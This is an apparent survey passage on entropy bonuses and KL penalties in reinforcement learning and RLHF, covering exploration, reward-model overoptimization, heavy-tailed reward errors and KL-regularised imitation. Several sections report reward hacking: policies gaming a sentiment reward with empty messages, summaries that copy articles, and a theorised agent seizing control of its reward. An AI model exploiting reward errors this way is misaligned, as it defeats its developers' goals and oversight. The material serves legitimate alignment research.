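Suppose an agent must pass through 20 states in a row, with two moves to choose from in each. One move leads to the next state and the other to a dead end, where the agent still has two moves but neither has any effect. Every episode lasts exactly 20 moves, and the only reward comes after the twentieth correct move. An agent that chooses uniformly at random succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 episodes. Until the first success, every reward is zero and the uniform policy maximizes the entropy bonus, because its entropy is already ln 2 in every state, the maximum for two moves. No coefficient on the bonus can therefore improve the agent's chance of success.

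An agent that remembers which moves led to the dead end and tries untested ones instead needs at most 21 episodes, because each failure rules out one wrong move. This exploration is directed because the agent chooses actions for what it could learn from them. Random exploration is undirected, and in a long chain the agent's random actions almost always undo its progress.

Osband and colleagues used a harder chain in the paper that criticized dropout. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and falls one row per step while moving left or right. Which of its two actions means "right" differs from square to square. Each move right costs 0.01/N, and only an agent that moves right every time collects the reward of 1. Because of this small cost, exploring with an entropy bonus is less effective than choosing actions at random. With N = 20 and an entropy coefficient of 0.01, an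 agent that has learned the costs but not yet found the reward maximizes the combined objective by moving right 48.75% of the time. It would need about 1.7 million episodes on average to find the reward, or about 290 million with a coefficient of 0.001.

Osband and colleagues' own agent used 20 networks, each adding a fixed random function to the part it learned. The networks' predictions converged for squares the agent had visited but still differed for the rest. The agent picked one network for each episode and followed it throughout, so a network that overrated an unvisited square could lead the agent all the way there. In tests with N up to 60, its learning time grew roughly as N³, compared with at least 2ᴺ for agents that explore by acting at random. Like dropout, a bonus for rarely visited squares scaled badly, even with exact visit counts, so directing exploration somewhere new is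 not enough by itself.

None of these agents had an entropy bonus. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) tested soft Q-learning, which includes the bonus when it estimates the value of each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value/τ). On a similar chain, soft Q-learning failed to scale, whether it stored values in a table or used a neural network. Thompson sampling scaled well in both cases.

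O'Donoghue and colleagues challenged a popular theoretical argument for maximizing entropy. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, showed that maximizing reward and entropy together is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference in deterministic environments and to approximate inference in others. This equivalence makes the policy's probabilities look like beliefs about which action is best, and sampling from them look like a principled way to explore. O'Donoghue and colleagues argued that these probabilities bear no close relation to what the agent should believe given its data, because the calculation leaves out epistemic uncertainty.

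They illustrated the objection with a choice among N actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 or −2, fixed from the start but unknown to the agent. All the others give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent with many turns ahead tries the second action once, losing at most 3 in reward compared with the first action, and then knows which action is best. But if 2 and −2 are equally likely, the second action's expected reward is 0, and the entropy-maximizing policy depends only on expected rewards. With ten actions, it chooses the second about once in 25 turns at a coefficient of 1, and about once in 200,000 at a coefficient of 0.1. Raising the coefficient makes the agent try the second action sooner, but also makes it waste turns on actions it already knows to be worse.

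O'Donoghue and colleagues measured each agent's regret, averaged over the two possibilities. The best possible agent had a regret of 1.5 and Thompson sampling had a regret of 2, regardless of the number of actions. Soft Q-learning's regret grew with the number of actions, even at the best coefficient. Their preferred remedy, K-learning, still chooses actions with probability proportional to an exponential, but it gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often, and it sets the coefficient by a schedule. In their worked example, K-learning tried the unknown action first with probability 0.94.

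They concluded only that entropy-based methods can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, which is often the case in simulated walking with frequent rewards. Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016) had reached a similar view four years earlier in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*. In their experiments the entropy bonus helped against local optima, but they considered it ineffective for long action sequences with a single reward at the end, and found that it needed a small coefficient to avoid too much random behaviour. Their alternative gave extra weight to sequences whose reward was high compared with the probability the policy gave them. It learned to add multi-digit numbers from reward alone, and two of five runs correctly added 2,000-digit numbers after training on sequences of at most 33 digits.

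### Entropy when there is nothing to explore

If the bonus is a poor way to find distant rewards, its success elsewhere needs another explanation. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, looked for one by removing the need for exploration. They used a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. Because they knew all the rewards and the effect of every move, they could compute the exact gradient without sampling, so exploration could not add any information.

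About a quarter of the random starting points still led to the worse reward. With an entropy bonus that was reduced during training, none did. A lack of data could not have caused the failure that the bonus fixed.

To see how, they started from a policy that had settled on the worse reward and changed its parameters in many random directions. Without the bonus, the objective was almost flat around this policy and no sampled direction improved it, but with the bonus many did. They also evaluated policies along the straight line between the poor solution and a good one. The original objective had a deep valley between them, but with the bonus and more random policies, the objective became smooth along the line and in some cases rose all the way to the good solution.

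Averaging over random actions blurs an objective in the way a soft lens blurs a photograph. Suppose that the reward for an action a contains a ripple cos(ka), and the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its action. The average reward then contains

exp(−k²σ²/2) cos(ka).

With σ = 0.5, a broad wave with k = 1 keeps 88% of its height, while a fine ripple with k = 10 almost disappears. Gradient ascent can then follow the broad slope without stopping at small peaks. But the blurred objective is less accurate, which is a reason to reduce the randomness towards the end of training.

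Ahmed and colleagues next studied simulated robots, whose policies chose actions from a Gaussian distribution. The entropy of this distribution depends only on its standard deviation, σ, so they set σ directly instead of using a bonus. They tested each trained policy without noise. On Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with σ above 0.1 learned faster and finished with two to eight times the reward of policies trained with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate was ten times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. This is consistent with a smoother objective, since large steps are safer when the slope changes slowly. On HalfCheetah, σ barely affected the shape of the objective, and every setting reached a similar final reward.

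These robot experiments are weaker evidence than the grid experiment. A larger σ also takes the robot through more varied states, so smoothing and exploration change together. Ahmed and colleagues argue that HalfCheetah counts against the exploration account, because too little noise should have hurt performance there as well, but that task may need little exploration. Each average covers only five runs, and some pairs of solutions on the other two robots had no rising path between them at any level of entropy. The grid result shows that the bonus can help without exploration, but it doesn't rule out that the bonus sometimes helps through exploration.

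### Faster convergence and robustness

Theoretical work from 2020 also found that the bonus makes optimization easier. In the two-action example, the gradient without a bonus is p(1 − p)Δ, which shrinks as p approaches 1, so the probability of the worse action falls only in proportion to 1/t after t steps. With the bonus, z approaches the finite value Δ/τ, where p(1 − p) is still well above zero, and the remaining error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. Jincheng Mei and colleagues proved that the same difference in speed holds for tabular softmax policies, which store a separate number for every action in every state. Their proofs assume exact gradients, so they don't involve exploration either.

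Training with an entropy bonus is faster, but it converges to the best policy for reward plus entropy. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1 and 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.1, that policy takes the worse action 27% of the time. To reach the best policy for reward alone, a developer has to lower the coefficient during training and lose some of the speed.

Randomness can also be worth keeping after training. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved in 2021 that maximizing entropy protects a policy against some changes in its rewards and surroundings. For a single decision among N actions, the reward part follows from an identity:

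E[r] + τH(π) − τ ln N = min over q of Σ π(a)[r(a) − τ ln(Nq(a))].

Here q can be any probability distribution over the actions. The right-hand side is what the policy earns against an opponent who sees the policy, then lowers the rewards where q is above 1/N and raises them elsewhere. With two actions and τ = 0.1, the opponent can reduce the reward of an agent that always makes the same choice by 0.069, but cannot reduce the reward of one that mixes the two evenly. Eysenbach and Levine also proved a lower bound on performance when the way the environment responds to actions changes. The guarantee covers only disturbances within a set that depends on the coefficient, so it does not make a policy robust in general.

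By 2020, the evidence was strongest that entropy bonuses did something close to what Williams originally intended, which was to keep a policy from settling too soon. In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, a comment beside the entropy term in the PPO code still describes the term's purpose more broadly as exploration, although its default coefficient is zero.

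## The KL penalty enters language-model training (2017–2023)

An entropy bonus pulls a policy towards choosing uniformly at random, which in a language model would produce a string of unrelated tokens. A KL penalty pulls it towards a reference model that already writes well. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), presented at a conference in 2017, applied this penalty to a network that had learned to write melodies from examples but whose tunes wandered and repeated notes. The researchers kept a fixed copy of the network and trained another copy to follow rules of music theory, with a penalty for its KL divergence from the fixed copy. People rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing.

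The aim was to keep "information originally learned from data, as well as sample diversity", because hand-written rewards for music are never complete. The penalty has a separate part for each:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ln π_ref] + H(π).

The first part of the KL penalty rewards output that is likely under the reference model, and the second is an entropy bonus. Jaques and colleagues also tested a version with only the first part, and pointed out that its best policy always makes the same choice in a given state.

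### Learning a reward from people's choices

RLHF replaces hand-written rules with a reward learned from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts, with their answers, to produce the reference model.

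The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. For each pair of answers, its loss was

−ln σ(r_preferred − r_other), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If one answer scores 2 points more than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time.

In the last step, PPO trained the language model to maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, with the penalty applied at each token. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

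### Fluency, diversity and an accurate reward model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had already used the same penalty on GPT-2, and gave it "several purposes". It acted as an entropy bonus. It also kept the policy from moving "too far from the range where r is valid", since a reward model trained on ordinary text may be wrong about strange text. In tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues repeated the first two reasons in a 2020 paper on summarization. Ouyang and colleagues gave only one, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

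The penalty visibly helped keep text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model without it to write cheerful continuations of stories, using an automatic sentiment score as the reward. The model produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" When they trained a model with the penalty and a reward learned from 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

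In the same project, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. It also changed the sign of the KL penalty, so that training still pulled the model towards natural language. The labelling instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The penalty had kept the text fluent, as intended, but it did not protect against a reversed objective.

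### The best policy under the penalty

The formula for the best policy takes only a few lines to derive. Write y for a complete answer and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref:

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

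The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Since exp(r/β) is always positive for a finite reward, π* gives an answer zero probability only if the reference model does. Language models calculate their probabilities with exponentials, which are never exactly zero, so in principle the penalty rules out no answer. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of one in a million, and the reward model gives that answer 2 points and every other answer 0. With β = 0.1, the coefficient that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, exp(r/β) for that answer is exp(20), or about 485 million. The best policy then gives that answer 99.8% of the time. Its divergence from the reference model is about 13.8 nats, so the penalty is about 1.4, which is less than the 2 points it gains.

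Actual training may never find such an answer. In one task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible score at each KL divergence. After two million continuations, their policies still scored well below that, although longer training closed most of the gap. Some of the protection therefore comes from incomplete optimization, which the formula does not include.

Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target, such as 10 nats for cheerful continuations, and adjusted β as training went on:

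β ← β(1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

This changes β by up to 2% per update, much like the Lagrangian method for constraints. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers later went back to a small fixed coefficient, such as 0.05 in the open-instruct training code.

### The Bayesian defence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the best argument for the penalty, which treats it as part of Bayesian inference rather than as a safety limit. When training uses reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. One unwanted result is a model that answers every request for a story with the same story. With the penalty, the best policy is π*, which has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with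 the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward. By the identity above, training minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to this posterior. This is variational inference, the method that Gal and Ghahramani had used to interpret dropout.

On this view, the penalty helps define what developers want, which is text like the reference model's but with more weight on good answers. This accounts for both fluency and diversity. Korbak and colleagues add that maximizing reward without the penalty makes language models degenerate, while some methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work about as well as RLHF without any reinforcement learning. They attribute RLHF's success to the divergence.

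The Bayesian view also makes it easy to express an absolute prohibition. To forbid curse words, one can multiply π_ref by a factor that is 0 for text with a curse and 1 for other text, then rescale. (The paper has the two values reversed.) The factor of 0 corresponds to a reward of minus infinity, which a learned reward model never outputs.

However, a posterior can be wrong if its evidence is wrong, and here the evidence comes from the reward model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy, that language models can exploit its errors, and that their view so far gives little help in choosing settings. β gives the reward the same weight everywhere, even on unfamiliar text where the reward model is least reliable and a careful Bayesian would trust it less. The argument therefore supports using the penalty to keep text fluent and varied, but not to correct a faulty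 reward.

The KL penalty also did not fully preserve the original model's abilities. After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising β, the penalty's weight, but this lowered reward substantially, and performance on the two tests never fully recovered, even with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training worked better, and at one setting it restored performance on both tests with little loss of reward. The penalty probably fell short because it measures changes only in answers to the training prompts, which were mostly customer requests rather than reading-comprehension questions.

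### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers to a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. An answer must be among the n samples to be chosen, so this method can make it at most n times as likely as before, a firm limit that the KL penalty does not provide.

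To find the divergence, let u be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n samples. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives 1.84 nats. Even n = 1,000 gives only about 6 nats.

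Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but its derivation assumes that no single answer has a noticeable share of the probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence. If the reference model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one. The divergence is then about 0.69 nats (the logarithm of 2), well below the formula's 1.84. The formula should be close for long answers that the model could word in very many ways.

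### Proxy reward and gold reward

To test whether the penalty protects against a faulty reward model, researchers need to know the true reward, and human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

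With both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Writing d for √KL(π‖π_ref), Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d).

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each of the two methods; a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

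Larger proxy models gave smaller values of b, and so higher peaks in gold reward. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

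Gao and colleagues ran all these PPO experiments with no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, they varied the penalty coefficient, using a language model and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with and without the penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence from the starting policy. Runs with the penalty settled at an earlier point on that curve, so the penalty affected the gold reward much as early stopping would. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them.

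The formula for π* makes this less surprising. π* earns the highest average proxy reward of any policy with the same divergence, but the objective does not include the gold reward. A penalty can therefore make training more efficient at raising the proxy without any benefit to the gold reward.

The result comes from one pair of model sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows the growth of the divergence even without a penalty. Gao and colleagues observed that this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and did not know why. A penalty that acts like early stopping can still be useful, because developers want to stop before the peak. But the peak's position depends on the reward model, so choosing the right coefficient requires the same checks against human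 judgment as choosing when to stop.

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this rise and fall in 2020 with human readers instead of a synthetic judge. The readers' opinion of the summaries eventually dropped as the policy moved further from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, and the formula for the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

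The synthetic set-up leaves out any difference between the labels and what the designers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues had found such a difference in summaries of news articles. Their model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, yet people preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases, perhaps because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A policy can still learn to copy even if it stays where the reward model correctly predicts people's choices.

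Gao and colleagues also doubted that a KL budget measures how much optimization has occurred. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so knowing how many nats are safe for one method is of little help in setting a limit for the other. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward. Other changes, "extremely small but well targeted", could alter its behaviour substantially within a small budget. Other researchers proved in 2024 that this is possible.

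## Small KL divergence with bad behaviour: the results of 2024

A KL penalty averages over everything a policy writes, so a policy that changes only a tiny share of its answers incurs only a very small penalty. How much reward it can gain this way depends on how highly the reward model scores the policy's rarest answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when the gain can be large. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error.

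### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The upper tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > t) of exceeding a high value t. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(at) P(X > t) grows without limit for every a > 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are a well-known heavy-tailed case.

Kwa and colleagues first prove that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an average reward as high as one likes at a KL divergence as small as one likes. Suppose P(reward > t) = 1/t² for every t above 1, which makes the average reward 2. Only one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000, but the answers that do average 20,000. Now raise their combined probability to 0.001 and scale all other answers down slightly. The average reward rises by about 0.001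 × 20,000 = 20, and the divergence is

0.001 ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0105 nats.

Moving a probability of 0.00001 above t = 1,000,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats, and higher thresholds bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. No value of β can prevent this, because β multiplies a divergence that is already negligible. The constant Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists.

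The second theorem states that if the reference distribution is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero with the divergence. If P(reward > t) = e^(−t), for example, raising the average by 20 requires a divergence of at least about 17 nats, and a divergence of 0.0105 nats allows a gain of at most about 0.15.

A third theorem extends the first to language models, where the policy chooses tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof multiplies the probability of every complete answer whose reward is above the threshold by the same factor, then derives the next-token probabilities that give this new distribution over answers.

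If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, some policies therefore earn enormous rewards with almost no divergence from the reference model, while the true value of their answers can hardly rise. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They prove only that such a policy is no better than the reference model on average, which is a weaker result than the name suggests. In the example above, 999 answers in 1,000 still come from the reference model's distribution.

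They also prove only that these policies exist, not that training finds them. With a fixed β, they think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing. They consider the failure more plausible when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Under a cap, the policy can keep raising its reward by making its rare hacked answers more extreme. To stay within the cap, it has to hack less often or let its ordinary answers get worse, and once the hacked rewards are large, it loses less reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

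### Why light tails are not enough

Their fourth theorem is more encouraging. If V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, lowering β raises the true value of the best policy's answers without limit. The theorem as stated omits a necessary assumption, which Kwa and colleagues give in their discussion: the error must be independent of the true value. The reason is easy to see when the tails are light enough for Z to be finite at every β. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by

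exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

If V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The policy favours valuable answers exactly as it would with a perfect reward model, and the only difference is that part of its divergence comes from selecting for error.

If the error is not independent of the true value V, even a reward model that is right on average can fail. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Answers with V between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others get no error. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of answers above it stays bounded and approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but mediocre answers with V close to 1 need the least error to pass.) The average true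 value under the best policy with a KL penalty approaches the same limit as β falls.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's for the Llama texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous.

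Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one earned a reward of only 2.24, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

Kwa and colleagues had therefore not found catastrophic Goodhart in a real system. Their search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. On these measurements, heavy tails also do not explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is dependence between error and true value, though OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

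### Bounded rewards and harsher penalties

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward. If every answer scores between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average score to √(d/2) at a divergence of d nats, so a divergence of 0.0105 nats can raise the average by at most about 0.07. Game-playing programs have long used rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding can itself distort the reward when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

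Another remedy is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α above 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders penalize large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. At order 2, the Rényi divergence equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. In the example with the 1/t² tail, both ways of gaining 20 have an order-2 divergence of 4.6 nats, while their KL divergences are 0.0105 and 0.00015 nats.

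Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite when the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This covers some heavy tails, since θ can be below 1. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi divergences also kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. The theorem does not cover power-law tails, which are heavier. With a tail of t^(−1.5), the order-2 divergence needed for a fixed gain again falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

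Neither remedy makes the reward model more accurate. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, points out that if the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the reward alone determines which one the optimal policy prefers, even if the reward is wrong.

The reward model can also look accurate until training begins. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which the reference model gives a bad answer with some small probability, say 0.001. Good answers should score 0 and bad ones −1, but an automated judge scores bad answers 1. On answers sampled from the reference model, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. Yet with β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the judge's score minus the KL penalty gives bad answers 96% of the time, at a divergence of 6.4 nats. The rewards here take only two values, so heavy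 tails do not cause this failure.

Their remedy is to have experts label, before training, answers sampled from a policy already optimized against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on that policy's less likely answers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally rare bad answers, and each label corrects the judge only on the answer labelled. By their theorem, about 20,000 labels chosen this way are enough, with 95% confidence, to correct the judge on all the bad answers. With 1.8 million labels on ordinary samples from the reference model, at least a fifth of the trained policy's answers would probably still be bad. A real judge can generalize from its corrections, so the difference between the two methods should be smaller in practice. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with the chosen samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples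 did not.

### When the reference model is an imitation

In practice, the reference model is usually a network trained to predict what people write, so it only approximates the people whom developers trust. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that staying close to such a model does not keep a policy close to the people it imitates.

A policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitator of a trusted person and still do things the person never would. One reason is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that limits how far apart two points can be if both are close to a third. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator takes it with probability 0.005 and otherwise matches the person. Then KL(person‖imitator) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. Training an imitator to predict the person's behaviour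 minimizes this divergence, which stays small even though the imitator sometimes takes the action. If a policy copies the imitator exactly, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

A careful imitator should also leave these probabilities above zero, because its training data do not determine what the person would do in a situation unlike any in the data. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of the person. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), with length measured in bits. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor.

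The proof takes any program that might describe the person and adds code to it. The longer program makes the same predictions as the original until some event E first happens, and from then on it searches for actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. The added code has to describe E, the reward function, the target level of reward and the search. If this takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Because both programs make the same predictions until E happens, data from before E cannot change the ratio of their weights.

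The same construction works for every program, so when E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict the person will now start maximizing reward. A policy that starts maximizing reward at that point gives each sequence of actions at most 2^Δ times the probability the imitator gives it, so its KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ ln 2 nats. (The published theorem gives a looser bound, Δ/ln 2.) If the added code takes 1,000 bits, the limit is 693 nats, however long the policy acts. The policy can also imitate people until E happens, which leaves all of the allowed divergence available for that moment.

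More training data helps very little. As more kinds of event occur, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem covers only high reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that nearly maximal reward is dangerous when the reward is imperfect, because an agent might get it by seizing control of the reward itself. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and in new situations a real network may assign meaningful probability to far fewer actions than Solomonoff induction would.

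Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) had found such a case in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. They trained networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks. Each network predicted a mean action and a standard deviation σ, which collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations. If a policy has the same σ as the imitator and its mean action differs by 1, the divergence is 1/(2σ²), which is 0.5 nats for σ = 1 and 5,000 for σ = 0.01. In unfamiliar states, the penalty therefore pulled the policy strongly towards the imitator's poor guesses. Rudner and colleagues got much better results with a Gaussian process as the reference, because its uncertainty grows away from the data. But in Cohen and colleagues' proof, the policy exploits that wider uncertainty.

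### The teacher that said nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation of 256 tokens, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, the policy received an automatic sentiment score between 0 and 1 as its reward. Mixtral was also the teacher's reference model.

The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and with a coefficient large enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. They then built a network that takes a KL budget as an input and cannot exceed it, so the experiment tested a hard limit on the expected divergence for the whole conversation. They gave some policies a budget of 10 nats and others 20.

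The policies with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and when both sides send empty messages, many more replies fit into 256 tokens. The policies used much of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. The policies then used more of the budget to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies. The 10-nat policies used almost their whole budget on making the conversation silent, but could not make the silence permanent.

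GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and said which teacher was better. The figures are the percentage of comparisons each side won.

| Comparison | Policy with the larger budget | Base model or policy with the smaller budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3 | 88.7 |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3 | 84.7 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 | 82.3 |

A divergence of 10 nats is roughly what results from always choosing behaviour that had a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from the people who wrote the training text than from Mixtral, but they could not directly measure its distance from those people.

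The experiment supports the paper's claim that, with only a small KL divergence, a policy can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, because silence would be simple whatever the reward. The researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others, so the results cover only runs in which optimization succeeded within the KL limit.

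### Total and per-token budgets

A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token, but it can still allow a large change in behaviour. Switching to silence adds a lot of KL divergence once, and staying silent adds almost none. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the policies on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, the average budget per token halved, but silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. They advise developers to think in terms of the total KL divergence.

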